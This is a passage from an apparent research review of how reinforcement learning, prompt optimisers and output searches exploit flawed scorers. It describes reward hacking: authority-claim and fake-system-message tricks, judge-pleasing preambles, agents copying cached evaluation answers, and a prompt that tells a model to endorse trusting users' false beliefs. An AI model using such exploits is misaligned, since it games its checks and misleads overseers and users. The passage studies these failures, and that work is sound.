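In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded before training which pattern they expected to win. Four of these runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern masked, meaning a rule rejected it whatever the judge's verdict. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. The winner did not change in either of the two runs that masked the pattern the judge accepted most often. Masking the previous winner delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another.

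The missed prediction was for a run against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. A fake system message ranked first by exposure, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting model's answers, so answers with the message scored little better than average, and the message did not spread. A claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure, spread instead.

The other six runs tested exposure at lower seeding rates. The researchers seeded each starting model with only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently. In the first four rows below, the judge accepted the pattern with lower exposure more often. In the last two, the model produced that pattern more often. An "authority claim" is an assertion that the author's advanced algorithms have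 confirmed the answer, and a "proof claim" is an assertion that unnamed theorems prove it.

| Pattern with higher exposure | Other seeded pattern | Predicted step | Actual step | Other pattern takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim (3.33) | Proof claim (1.35) | 82 | 60 | never |
| Authority claim (3.37) | Proof claim (0.89) | 81 | 50 | step 70 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 | 40 | step 50 |
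| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 | 40 | step 170 |
| Proof claim (3.23) | Fake system message (1.43) | 84 | 60 | never |
| Proof claim (3.66) | Fake system message (1.55) | 74 | 50 | never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took over first. Each takeover fell inside its 90% prediction window but came earlier than the central estimate, so exposure predicted the order of takeovers more reliably than their timing. These runs are the best evidence for exposure as a predictor, because each had its own starting model and the predictions could have been wrong.

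### Why exploitation came only on hard problems

The original model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in which set of problems they used. Exploitation occurred on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, but the arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect this result.

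GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted answer has a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the other answers in its group. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each has about 0.35, and if it accepts all eight, each has zero and the problem has no effect on training. On hard problems, an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group. In the first ten steps, exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore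 had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one, although judges accepted tricks equally often on both sets.

Rejected answers have a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. Lyu and colleagues build this into an expected-advantage score,

p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

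where q₀ is the share of the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. Take the pattern with p = 4% and a false-positive rate of 60%. With q₀ = 20%, its score is 0.04. With q₀ = 65%, the score is slightly negative, so training would make the pattern rarer despite the same exposure of 6.1. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did in fact fail to spread on the easy problems. The expected-advantage score named the same 12 winners in the main runs as exposure did, and it was better at ruling out these false alarms. It also missed the masking run that exposure missed.

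Models can exploit a flawed scorer even on easy problems. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, describes experiments in which a one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as avoiding commas, while a hidden bonus rewarded it for including the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of its texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, which it always satisfied, this took 47 steps. With seven rules of moderate difficulty and credit for each, it took 77. The reward was hand-coded, and the post gives only one figure for each setup, so the smaller differences may be noise.

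The two results are compatible if the exploits work differently. In the maths runs, a trick answer replaced an honest attempt and could earn no more than a correct answer, so it gained little when honest attempts usually succeeded. The word "silver" could be added to a text that already satisfied the rules, and once every text satisfied them, only the bonus made their scores differ. The claim to have checked the tax code, in the earlier example, can also be added to an answer that is already good, so easy questions would not protect against it.

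### When a second exploit replaces the first

Exposure describes the starting model, so its predictions stop holding as training changes the mix of answers. In three of the six low-share runs, the other seeded pattern took hold later and had replaced the first by the end of training.

The advantage formula explains how. Early in the first four runs in the table, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers. It accepted both seeded patterns far more often than that, so the one that collected rewards faster took the lead. Once authority claims fill most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches their own rate of 61%. Authority claims then stop gaining, but proof claims, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, still gain. In all six of the study's runs that had a later exploit, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the one that won first.

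The model also has to keep producing a replacement for it to take over. In one of the two runs that paired these claims, the model stopped producing proof claims before they could replace the authority claim. The three replacements had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. An audit of only the starting model would have passed them as harmless.

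### Other studies of when exploitation begins

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence that propensity matters. Its models solved arithmetic puzzles and could edit the program that checked their solutions. This scorer was hand-coded, not learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated when trained with reinforcement learning alone. When it was first fine-tuned on examples of which about 1.2% showed cheating, the same reinforcement learning led it to cheat on 96% of puzzles. In a separate test on three small models, cheating began earlier when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning examples showed it than when 5% did.

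The examples also seem to have influenced how the model cheated. The fine-tuned model overrode the test program, as some of its examples had done. A smaller model that learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number instead. Propensity alone isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat even after the same fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues report that in CATCH, another testbed, whose coding tasks contain deliberate loopholes, both initial propensity and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation emerges.

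A pattern can also become common because it tends to appear in good answers, before its own reward has much effect. Wang and colleagues planted known flaws in a language-model judge and compared how often each rewarded feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. On HealthBench, blessing phrases and certain favoured words were about equally common in both, and exploitation began at steps 68 and 91. Self-praise was rarer in successful answers and was not exploited until step 460. The order was the same on a second dataset, but there were only six such cases in total. This is a version of hitchhiking in which the feature also earns its own reward.

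Once exploitation has begun, its speed depends on how easily the model can produce the pattern. When asked directly, the model in that study followed a required format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On the second dataset, the format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

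Comparing whole training runs is harder than comparing patterns within one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on coding problems with hand-coded loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's answers exploited one. Runs with a higher rate of exploitation at the start did not reliably reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings differed. Generating more answers per problem could make runs reach it sooner, as the N in the exposure formula suggests. Presenting easy problems first could do the same, possibly because the hard problems, where exploits face less competition from honest answers, then come late in training. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical timing for a larger one with an error of 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five actual runs of the larger model.

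The exposure threshold of 1.92 was also measured under only one set of training conditions. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a bonus for using the word "Tuesday". The share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16% to 48% in 100 steps. If a batch of 128 means 128 stories, the starting exposure was about 0.2, well below the threshold. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, was 100 times higher than in the maths runs. The time a word took to spread also depended less steeply on its initial rarity. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but reached half of the stories only about four times as fast, in 11 steps instead of 45.

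Low propensities are difficult to measure. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each starting model on each set of problems, which could rule out propensities above about 0.075%. That was enough for their 300-step runs. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate rarer events by starting a model's reasoning with text that encouraged an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were about 100 to 100,000 times too low. Most of the early exploits that the researchers observed followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything, so the method was sampling the wrong kind of reasoning. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, although the experiment used supervised fine-tuning as a substitute for reinforcement learning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* instead asked models which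 solutions the tests would accept. The answers helped predict later exploitation while its visible rate was still low.

### From training to prompt and output search

The maths study trained one small model's weights on one kind of task, with 14 known families of trick answers whose rates were artificially raised. Applying its result to a search over prompts or outputs requires three further assumptions.

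In the search, the artifact's starting share and invention rate together play the role of propensity. Both can be measured beforehand by running the generator and the usual rewriting request a few thousand times.

The artifact must also survive rewriting. GRPO directly makes a rewarded pattern more likely, whereas a search depends on the inheritance rate discussed earlier. A model's memory of its own past attempts can also make a pattern more likely, without any change to the weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, without a learned scorer. The models could see their earlier games and had a way to look up the hidden word. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, and were much more likely to cheat if they had already done so in an earlier game.

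The most doubtful assumption is that acceptance by the scorer leads to survival in the same way in GRPO and in search. GRPO gives some credit to every accepted answer, while a search keeps only the candidates that outrank the others. The average false-positive rate over many problems is also the wrong number to use when a loop is searching for the answer to a single problem, because a deterministic judge either always accepts "{" for that problem or always rejects it. If it accepts, "{" ties with the correct answers, and which one spreads depends on propensity and inheritance.

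A prompt's score, by contrast, is an average over many questions. Suppose ordinary prompts score 20%, a common phrase leads to trick answers that the judge accepts on 60% of questions, and a much rarer phrase leads to trick answers that the judge accepts on 90%. With enough questions in the batch, the rarer phrase wins every comparison it enters. The common phrase would probably still spread first, as exposure predicts, but the rarer one would start to displace it as soon as it appeared and survived a rewrite. If ordinary prompts scored 75%, the common phrase would not spread, however often the rewriting model produced it.

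## What has happened when prompts were optimised?

Optimised prompts have scored higher because a judge preferred certain words, a parser assigned a default score, or a label in the test data was wrong. Only the first is an error in a learned scorer, but selection favours the higher-scoring prompts in the same way in all three cases.

### How a prompt optimiser works

Evolutionary optimisers vary a set of prompts and keep the ones that score well. Reflective optimisers also use a language model to read failed attempts and work out which instruction to change. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine the two methods. Their optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), starts with a pool that holds only the original prompt and reserves some of the training questions for validation. Each round has four steps:

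1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool and runs it on a small batch of questions.
2. A language model reads the parent prompt, the answers and working it produced, their scores and any written comments from the evaluator. It then rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless its average score beats the parent's.
4. A new prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the validation questions.

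Some rounds merge two prompts instead of rewriting one. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The design is meant to have a high inheritance rate, so that each prompt keeps the lessons of its ancestors. In one search task, the prompt grew from a single line asking for a query to a full page, with a list of lessons and an example about the population of Madeira. A rewriting model that keeps useful lessons will tend to keep exploits too, because both raise the score.

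Reflection also changes how often exploits arise. In the simple model described earlier, rewriting adds an artifact at a constant rate, whether or not the scorer rewards it. GEPA's rewriting model, however, receives the scores, and Agrawal and colleagues recommend also giving it the evaluator's comments, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items. This feedback helps make GEPA efficient. Across six tasks, it beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO by 6% on average, using as few as one thirty-fifth as many scored attempts. But if a judge's comments reveal which words raise its scores, the rewriting model can learn to use those words as readily as it learns to fix a real mistake.

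GEPA picks each parent prompt at random, so the best prompt is not always chosen. It first finds the prompts that score highest on each validation question, then drops any that another prompt matches on every question and beats on at least one. Each remaining prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of questions on which it scores highest. Suppose a prompt with an exploit scores highest on 60 of 100 validation questions, and four prompts without it score highest on ten each. The prompt with the exploit is then picked 60% of the time. If prompts with the exploit beat all others on all 100 questions, every later parent chosen by this rule will have the exploit. The rule therefore preserves alternatives to an exploit that works on only some questions, but not to one that works on all of them.

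Once the search ends, the model reads the chosen prompt before every later input, so an exploit in that prompt can affect answers that are never scored. Whether the chosen prompt contains the artifact then matters more than what share of the candidate pool does. An artifact found in only 5% of the pool still reaches every user if the chosen prompt has it.

### A production system and its judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt optimisation over several months of production use, mostly in legal and commercial document review. Nine of the ten test suites contained between 9 and 100 document-review cases each, and the tenth contained 54 directories of software. The optimiser went through roughly fifty rounds in total, about five per run.

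The system kept one current prompt for each task instead of a pool. One language model diagnosed the failures, another drafted a small edit, and a third graded the edit. A coordinating agent applied edits that passed this review and a set of mechanical checks, and kept them if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall. An artifact takes over a population of one as soon as the system accepts the edit that contains it. Because later edits change little of the text, the artifact's inheritance rate is then close to 1. Some of the incidents below come from early versions that lacked these controls.

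The clearest exploit of a learned scorer occurred in the compliance suites, where the agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A language-model judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

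Wahi argues that optimisation pressure must have led the optimiser to these words, because nothing in the edit history pointed to them. But the optimiser may have picked them up more simply, from the judge's verdicts. The model that diagnosed failures saw those verdicts alongside the failed cases, and in at least one case the judge had rejected a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. A few verdicts like that would be enough to teach an optimiser the vocabulary.

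If the judge rejected some sound explanations because of their wording, some of the new passes were deserved and the original 23.1% understated the explanations' quality. The preamble would still be an artifact, because it did not improve the explanations. Precision in finding defects is also only an indirect check on the quality of explanations.

It is also unclear which cases the percentages cover. Each compliance suite had between 9 and 19 cases, but a single set of cases would need at least 65 to give both 23.1% and 80.0%. The two rates must either pool several suites or cover different sets of cases, such as 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. The direction of the change is credible, but its size is uncertain.

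### Errors outside the judge

The other three incidents did not depend on a learned scorer's mistake. In an early prototype, the prompt under optimisation was itself a set of instructions for a judge, which rated software from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The loop's aim was to bring the judge's ratings closer to those of human experts. It went wrong as follows:

1. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder.
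2. Without a rubric, the judge returned ordinary prose that contained none of the expected rating fields.
3. The program that read the judge's output could not find any ratings, so it silently recorded a 3 for every quality.
4. The average error against the experts fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. The selection step promoted the prompt with the missing rubric as the winner.

A constant rating can beat a real one on this measure. Suppose experts give four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge is wrong by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is wrong by only 0.5, even though it rates good and bad programs the same. Wahi first writes that only a human audit caught the broken prompt, but later counts the incident among 13 rejections by automatic checks, so it is unclear whether those checks would have stopped the prompt on their own.

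In another incident, the optimiser removed correct instructions because of a wrong label. A data pipeline turned reviewers' feedback into reference labels and marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse.

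The artifact here is a missing instruction, so searching the prompt for suspicious text would not reveal it. Because the label is wrong, restoring the tax rules would lower the score, and further optimisation would favour leaving them out. A perfect judge would not have helped, since the error was in the reference answer it had to apply.

The last incident involved cheating by the agents that the prompts controlled. In early tests these agents could read files, and their working directories still contained results from previous evaluations. The agents found these results and copied the expected answers word for word. On a suite of 47 contract cases they scored 100%. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score on the same task was 68.1% (32 of 47). Across six suites, every run with cheating scored 100%, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The cheating was discovered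 because the agents gave the expected answer to a faulty case, which no honest agent would have given. Wahi later turned such cases into a deliberate test.

Wahi does not show that this behaviour spread through the selection of prompts, because the agents could find the files on their own regardless of the prompt. But this kind of cheating also stops the search from working. If every prompt scores 100%, helpful and harmful edits get the same score.

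These incidents come from a single author's field report on internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. All the agents and judges belonged to one family of models, and each pass rate comes from one run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case. The cached answers raised one suite by much more than that, from 6 correct cases out of 17 to all 17, but the smallest suite's rise from 8 out of 9 to 9 out of 9 could be chance. In the software suite, human experts labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the rest. Wahi came across the failures while pursuing other goals, so the report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

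*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that search exploits errors around the scorer. The researchers used a language model to write short programs that choose which parts of a model's working memory to discard. Hand-written code scored each program by how well the model still performed on a benchmark. In two of four runs, the winning program scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for a model that discards nothing. Rewriting had dropped a few characters from the line that selects what to keep, so the programs kept everything. After the researchers repaired that line, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. In a later run, a program with the same omission displaced one without it that had scored about 90.7. The search favoured high-scoring programs as parents, so the omission could pass to descendants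 just as a real improvement would, although reaching the top of the pool is not in itself a takeover.

### Can people read the exploit in the prompt?

Prompt optimisation stores what it learns as text, so an exploit may be easier to find there than in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested this by running GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

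- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- **Conversations about doubtful beliefs.** The reward favoured agreeing with simulated users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical users.
- **A word game.** The model built chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE and then criticised its own work. A language model graded the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could cost marks.

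Of the three settings, the word game most closely matches exploiting a learned scorer, because the grader's judgement could be swayed. In the other two, the researchers designed the reward to favour the bad behaviour.

The paper compared the optimised prompts with models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the same rewards at similar rates. It checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in "a significant majority of cases", while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

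One prompt from the conversation setting contained the complete rule. It told the model to search the user's history for signs of caution, such as consulting a doctor or checking facts, and to debunk the user's belief if it found them. If the user tended to act on advice without review, the prompt told the model to confirm the belief and support it with technical jargon.

The comparison somewhat favoured prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first, so there is little to learn from its written reasoning. They expect the reasoning to be more informative in coding tasks, where cheating usually takes planning.

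They then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. In general, the flawed reward fell, exploitation became rarer, and performance on the true goal improved. Deletion worked better here than in the tax example because these prompts still contained useful instructions.

In a few prompts, the deletion removed the main description of the exploit but left other lines that encouraged it. One such line described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When the hint in a multiple-choice question looked like a grading script, this line made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the conversation setting, an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Exploitation was still lower than before the deletion. A reader looking only for an explicit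 instruction to cheat would have missed these lines.

The prompt may also contain no trace of the exploit if the model was already inclined to use it. In an early version of the word game, the model was told to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism even before optimisation began. The model was already doing what was rewarded, so the prompt did not need an added instruction. To study the exploit, Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task to ask for as many objections as possible. Wahi's agents present the same difficulty, because they found the cached answers with their own tools.

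Even a clearly written exploit can look harmless. The preamble of standard terms in Wahi's compliance prompts would look like house style to a reader who did not know that the judge overrated those terms. The hack in the conversation setting was easier to recognise because it was an instruction to treat trusting users differently.

Prompt optimisation may also miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained models, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. Giving GEPA sample answers from a trained model narrowed the gap. Finding no exploits in an optimised prompt is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe to use for training.

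### When the feedback itself is corrupted

An attacker can also create an error for the optimiser to follow. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after its prompt was optimised on tampered data. Manipulated feedback increased compliance much more than harmful queries alone did, with two different optimisers.

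The choice of metric affected the model's safety even when nobody manipulated the feedback and safety was not an explicit target. Optimising for one helpfulness rating made the model slightly safer, perhaps because the rating also reflected harmlessness. Optimising for a correctness rating on the same queries made it less safe.

### Prompts that evolve without a stated objective

In all of these systems, the rewriting model has some information about the goal or the score. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that information in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They used populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

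In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, accuracy didn't matter and agents paid one unit per token of output (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents left the market when their balance fell below zero. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had a language model rewrite its prompt, asking only for variation. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model received any information about the payments or the results. In a neutral version without payments, two random agents left each round, and the prompts for their replacements came from random survivors.

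The table gives averages over ten runs of each version. A founding lineage is all the agents descended from one of the original 20.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final agents from the largest founding lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

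When output was expensive, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" became common and the agents stopped showing their working. Accuracy collapsed because it is tied to token use in this model, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The market measured output length correctly and did not overrate anything, so the short prompts were not exploits in the sense used here, but its prices did not account for accuracy. Optimising for one accurately measured quality can therefore damage another as badly as a scorer's mistake can.

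Like the Price equation, the neutral version separates the effects of selection from the changes the rewriting model makes on its own. Without selection, answers tended to become longer and more accurate, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The token market ended with far shorter and less accurate answers than the neutral version, so the rewriting model alone cannot explain the collapse. The market that fined wrong answers ended with higher accuracy than the neutral version, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not show that selection caused its rise in token use.

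At the start, the average agent lost about 215 units per round in the market with fines and 209 in the market with token charges. At 94% accuracy, the average agent in the market with fines earned about 70 units per round, so bankruptcies became rare. In the token market, the average agent still lost 60 units per round at 160 tokens per answer. Selection there therefore stayed strong, with about two replacements per round compared with 0.74 in the market with fines. This may be why a single lineage came to dominate the token market.

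The experiment used one model and one simple task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some of the settings after a pilot. It still shows that hiding the scores from the rewriting model does not prevent a harmful trait from spreading, because the choice of parents can spread the trait even if the model has no understanding of the goal.

Lineages and traits can also spread to different extents. In the market with fines, nearly all the final answers were correct, but about five lineages survived and the largest made up less than half of the population, so accurate behaviour must have been common in several of them. Counting the descendants of one successful prompt would have underestimated how far that behaviour had spread.

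## What has happened when outputs were optimised?

When a loop optimises outputs instead of prompts, the scorer rates the outputs directly, so any feature of an output can raise its score. Researchers have run such searches on images, essays, stories and computer code. Some searches ended up with mostly nonsense that scored almost perfectly, while others made outputs slightly worse in one respect and improved them more in another.

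### Images evolved against a classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a confidence for each class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used that confidence as the only score in an evolutionary search, which they had hoped would produce recognisable pictures. Their scorers were LeNet, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

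The search used an algorithm called MAP-Elites and kept an archive with one image per class. At each step, it picked an image from the archive, changed it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the classifier gave the new image a higher confidence for any class than that class's archived image, the new image replaced the archived one.

The researchers encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stored a separate value for every pixel and started from random noise. The indirect encoding stored a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

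| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The evolved digits looked nothing like digits. Even the least successful combination, the direct encoding against AlexNet, produced images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly. A confidence threshold would therefore not have separated the evolved images from real ones.

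On Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose the parents of each new generation of images, the same kind of indirect encoding had produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, so the encoding did not cause the unrecognisable images. Selection by the classifier favoured features that distinguished one class from the others, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, even when the rest of the object was missing. Many images repeated such a feature several times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because classifiers learn only to separate classes, so the region assigned to baseballs can extend far beyond images that look like one.

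Within a run, one design often filled the places of several related classes. Three kinds of lizard shared one design and three kinds of toy dog shared another, while a separate run found different designs for the same animals. No single design filled the archive, and the images varied widely. But the evolved digits all had the same defect. They contained the strokes that LeNet relied on but did not form a digit. Whether an artifact has taken over can therefore depend on how broadly "artifact" is defined.

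### Transfer and retraining

Some of these images also fooled networks that were not used in the search. When two photograph classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave 64.4% of the images the same label as the first, but both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. For a pair of digit classifiers, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. Checking the images with a second network would therefore have exposed many of the exploits, much as control scorers do in molecule design, but not those that fooled both networks.

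Averaging the confidence of three networks with different designs made the search harder but did not stop it. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had images with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median was 65.2%.

The researchers also tried to repair the classifiers by retraining them with the evolved images in a new class of "fooling images", then ran the search again. On digits, they repeated this until they had 14 retrained networks. The median confidence for new images was at least 97% in 12 of these networks, and 73% and 76% in the other two. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

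For a network trained on photographs, a single retraining with 9,000 evolved images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterns from the indirect encoding are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class, although it had not been trained on images like them, because it had learned the general look of the encoding. In a search that needed good pictures in that encoding, the same retraining would have led the network to reject many of them along with the exploits.

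Later searches, with newer scorers, have mostly failed in subtler ways. Their candidates are often readable or realistic, but score higher than they should.

### Essays revised on a judge's advice

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, starting from 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three human graders then scored each version against the same rubric. No grader saw more than one version from the same sequence of rewrites.

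The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one revision or declined in the last few revisions.

The researchers also had a second copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay using the same rubric but without access to the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the judge having the history of revisions.

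Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw one round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The two roles had more context in total in that setting than when both saw one round, so sharing the same context mattered more than its length.

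The paper suggests that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. That can be only part of the explanation, since the copy without the history was also the same model. Perhaps the judge gave higher scores when the author followed its advice, but the experiment did not test this.

GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are several generations old, so these gaps are a poor guide to how much current judges inflate scores.

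In the essay loop, each rewrite replaced the previous version regardless of its score, so there was no selection. In terms of the Price equation, all of the change came from rewriting. Keeping the highest-scoring of several rewrites in each round would have added selection for whatever the judge overrated.

A judge's scores can stay close to human ratings when outputs are repeatedly revised. In *LLM Review* (2026), several agents reviewed one another's creative writing, and the judge's average ratings differed from human ratings by at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 5. Most of the judge's scores peaked at three rounds. The agreement is weak evidence that the judge would remain reliable if outputs were strongly optimised against it, because the revisions did not keep raising its scores.

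### Stories near the top of the scale

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied MAP-Elites to text. A language model wrote stories about a spy and a politician, or opinions about eating vegetables. Another language model answered yes or no when asked whether each text was good or on topic, and the probability of a favourable answer was the quality score. The archive was divided by kind of text, for example along a range from horror to romance, and kept the highest-scoring text in each division.

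After the searches, human raters scored 140 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but the correlation disappeared for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. This is a serious weakness for a search, because selection pushes the population into that range, where the scorer may be useless for choosing among the best texts.

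The archive search produced a wider range of good texts, but human raters did not score its texts higher on average than texts written without it. Texts the model wrote by continuing from a fixed set of human-written examples averaged 4.13, compared with 3.90 for the archive search and 3.53 for a search that kept the 100 highest-scoring texts regardless of variety. Each average covers only 15 texts, and the two raters of a text differed by 0.9 points on average, so the order is uncertain.

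The starting texts seemed to matter more. The average human rating was 2.23 when the archive search began with texts the model had written without examples, and 3.90 when it began with human-written texts. The paper suggests that starting with the model's own texts led the search to unusual texts that exploited the scorer. If so, this resembles the maths experiments, where the starting model influenced which flaw was exploited during training.

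The exploit was more obvious when the researchers replaced the judge with a cruder scorer, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Each text's quality score was its similarity to the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts ended up as near-copies of that query. People preferred the texts selected by the language-model judge in all four versions of the search that the researchers compared, although each average covered only five texts.

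### Programs selected in a single round

Selection can inflate a judge's verdicts even without repeated rounds. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested best-of-16 selection on 1,920 programs. The judges had no reference solution, and unit tests served as the independent check. The paper's inflation measure is positive when a judge accepts too much and negative when it rejects too much. Under a strict instruction, it was 0.588 for Qwen3-1.7B, which judged its own programs, and 0.378 for the larger Qwen3-8B.

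Changing one word to make the instruction lenient instead of strict caused judges from the Llama and Mistral families to switch from rejecting too many programs to strongly overrating them, although the programs and test results stayed the same. A measurement of a judge's errors may therefore no longer hold after someone edits the judge's instructions.

Making the judge commit to its own solution before scoring reduced inflation for models that could solve the problems. It made inflation worse for Qwen3-1.7B, which could not solve them, presumably because a judge can't reliably assess someone else's program using its own incorrect solution.

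### Searching for better starting noise

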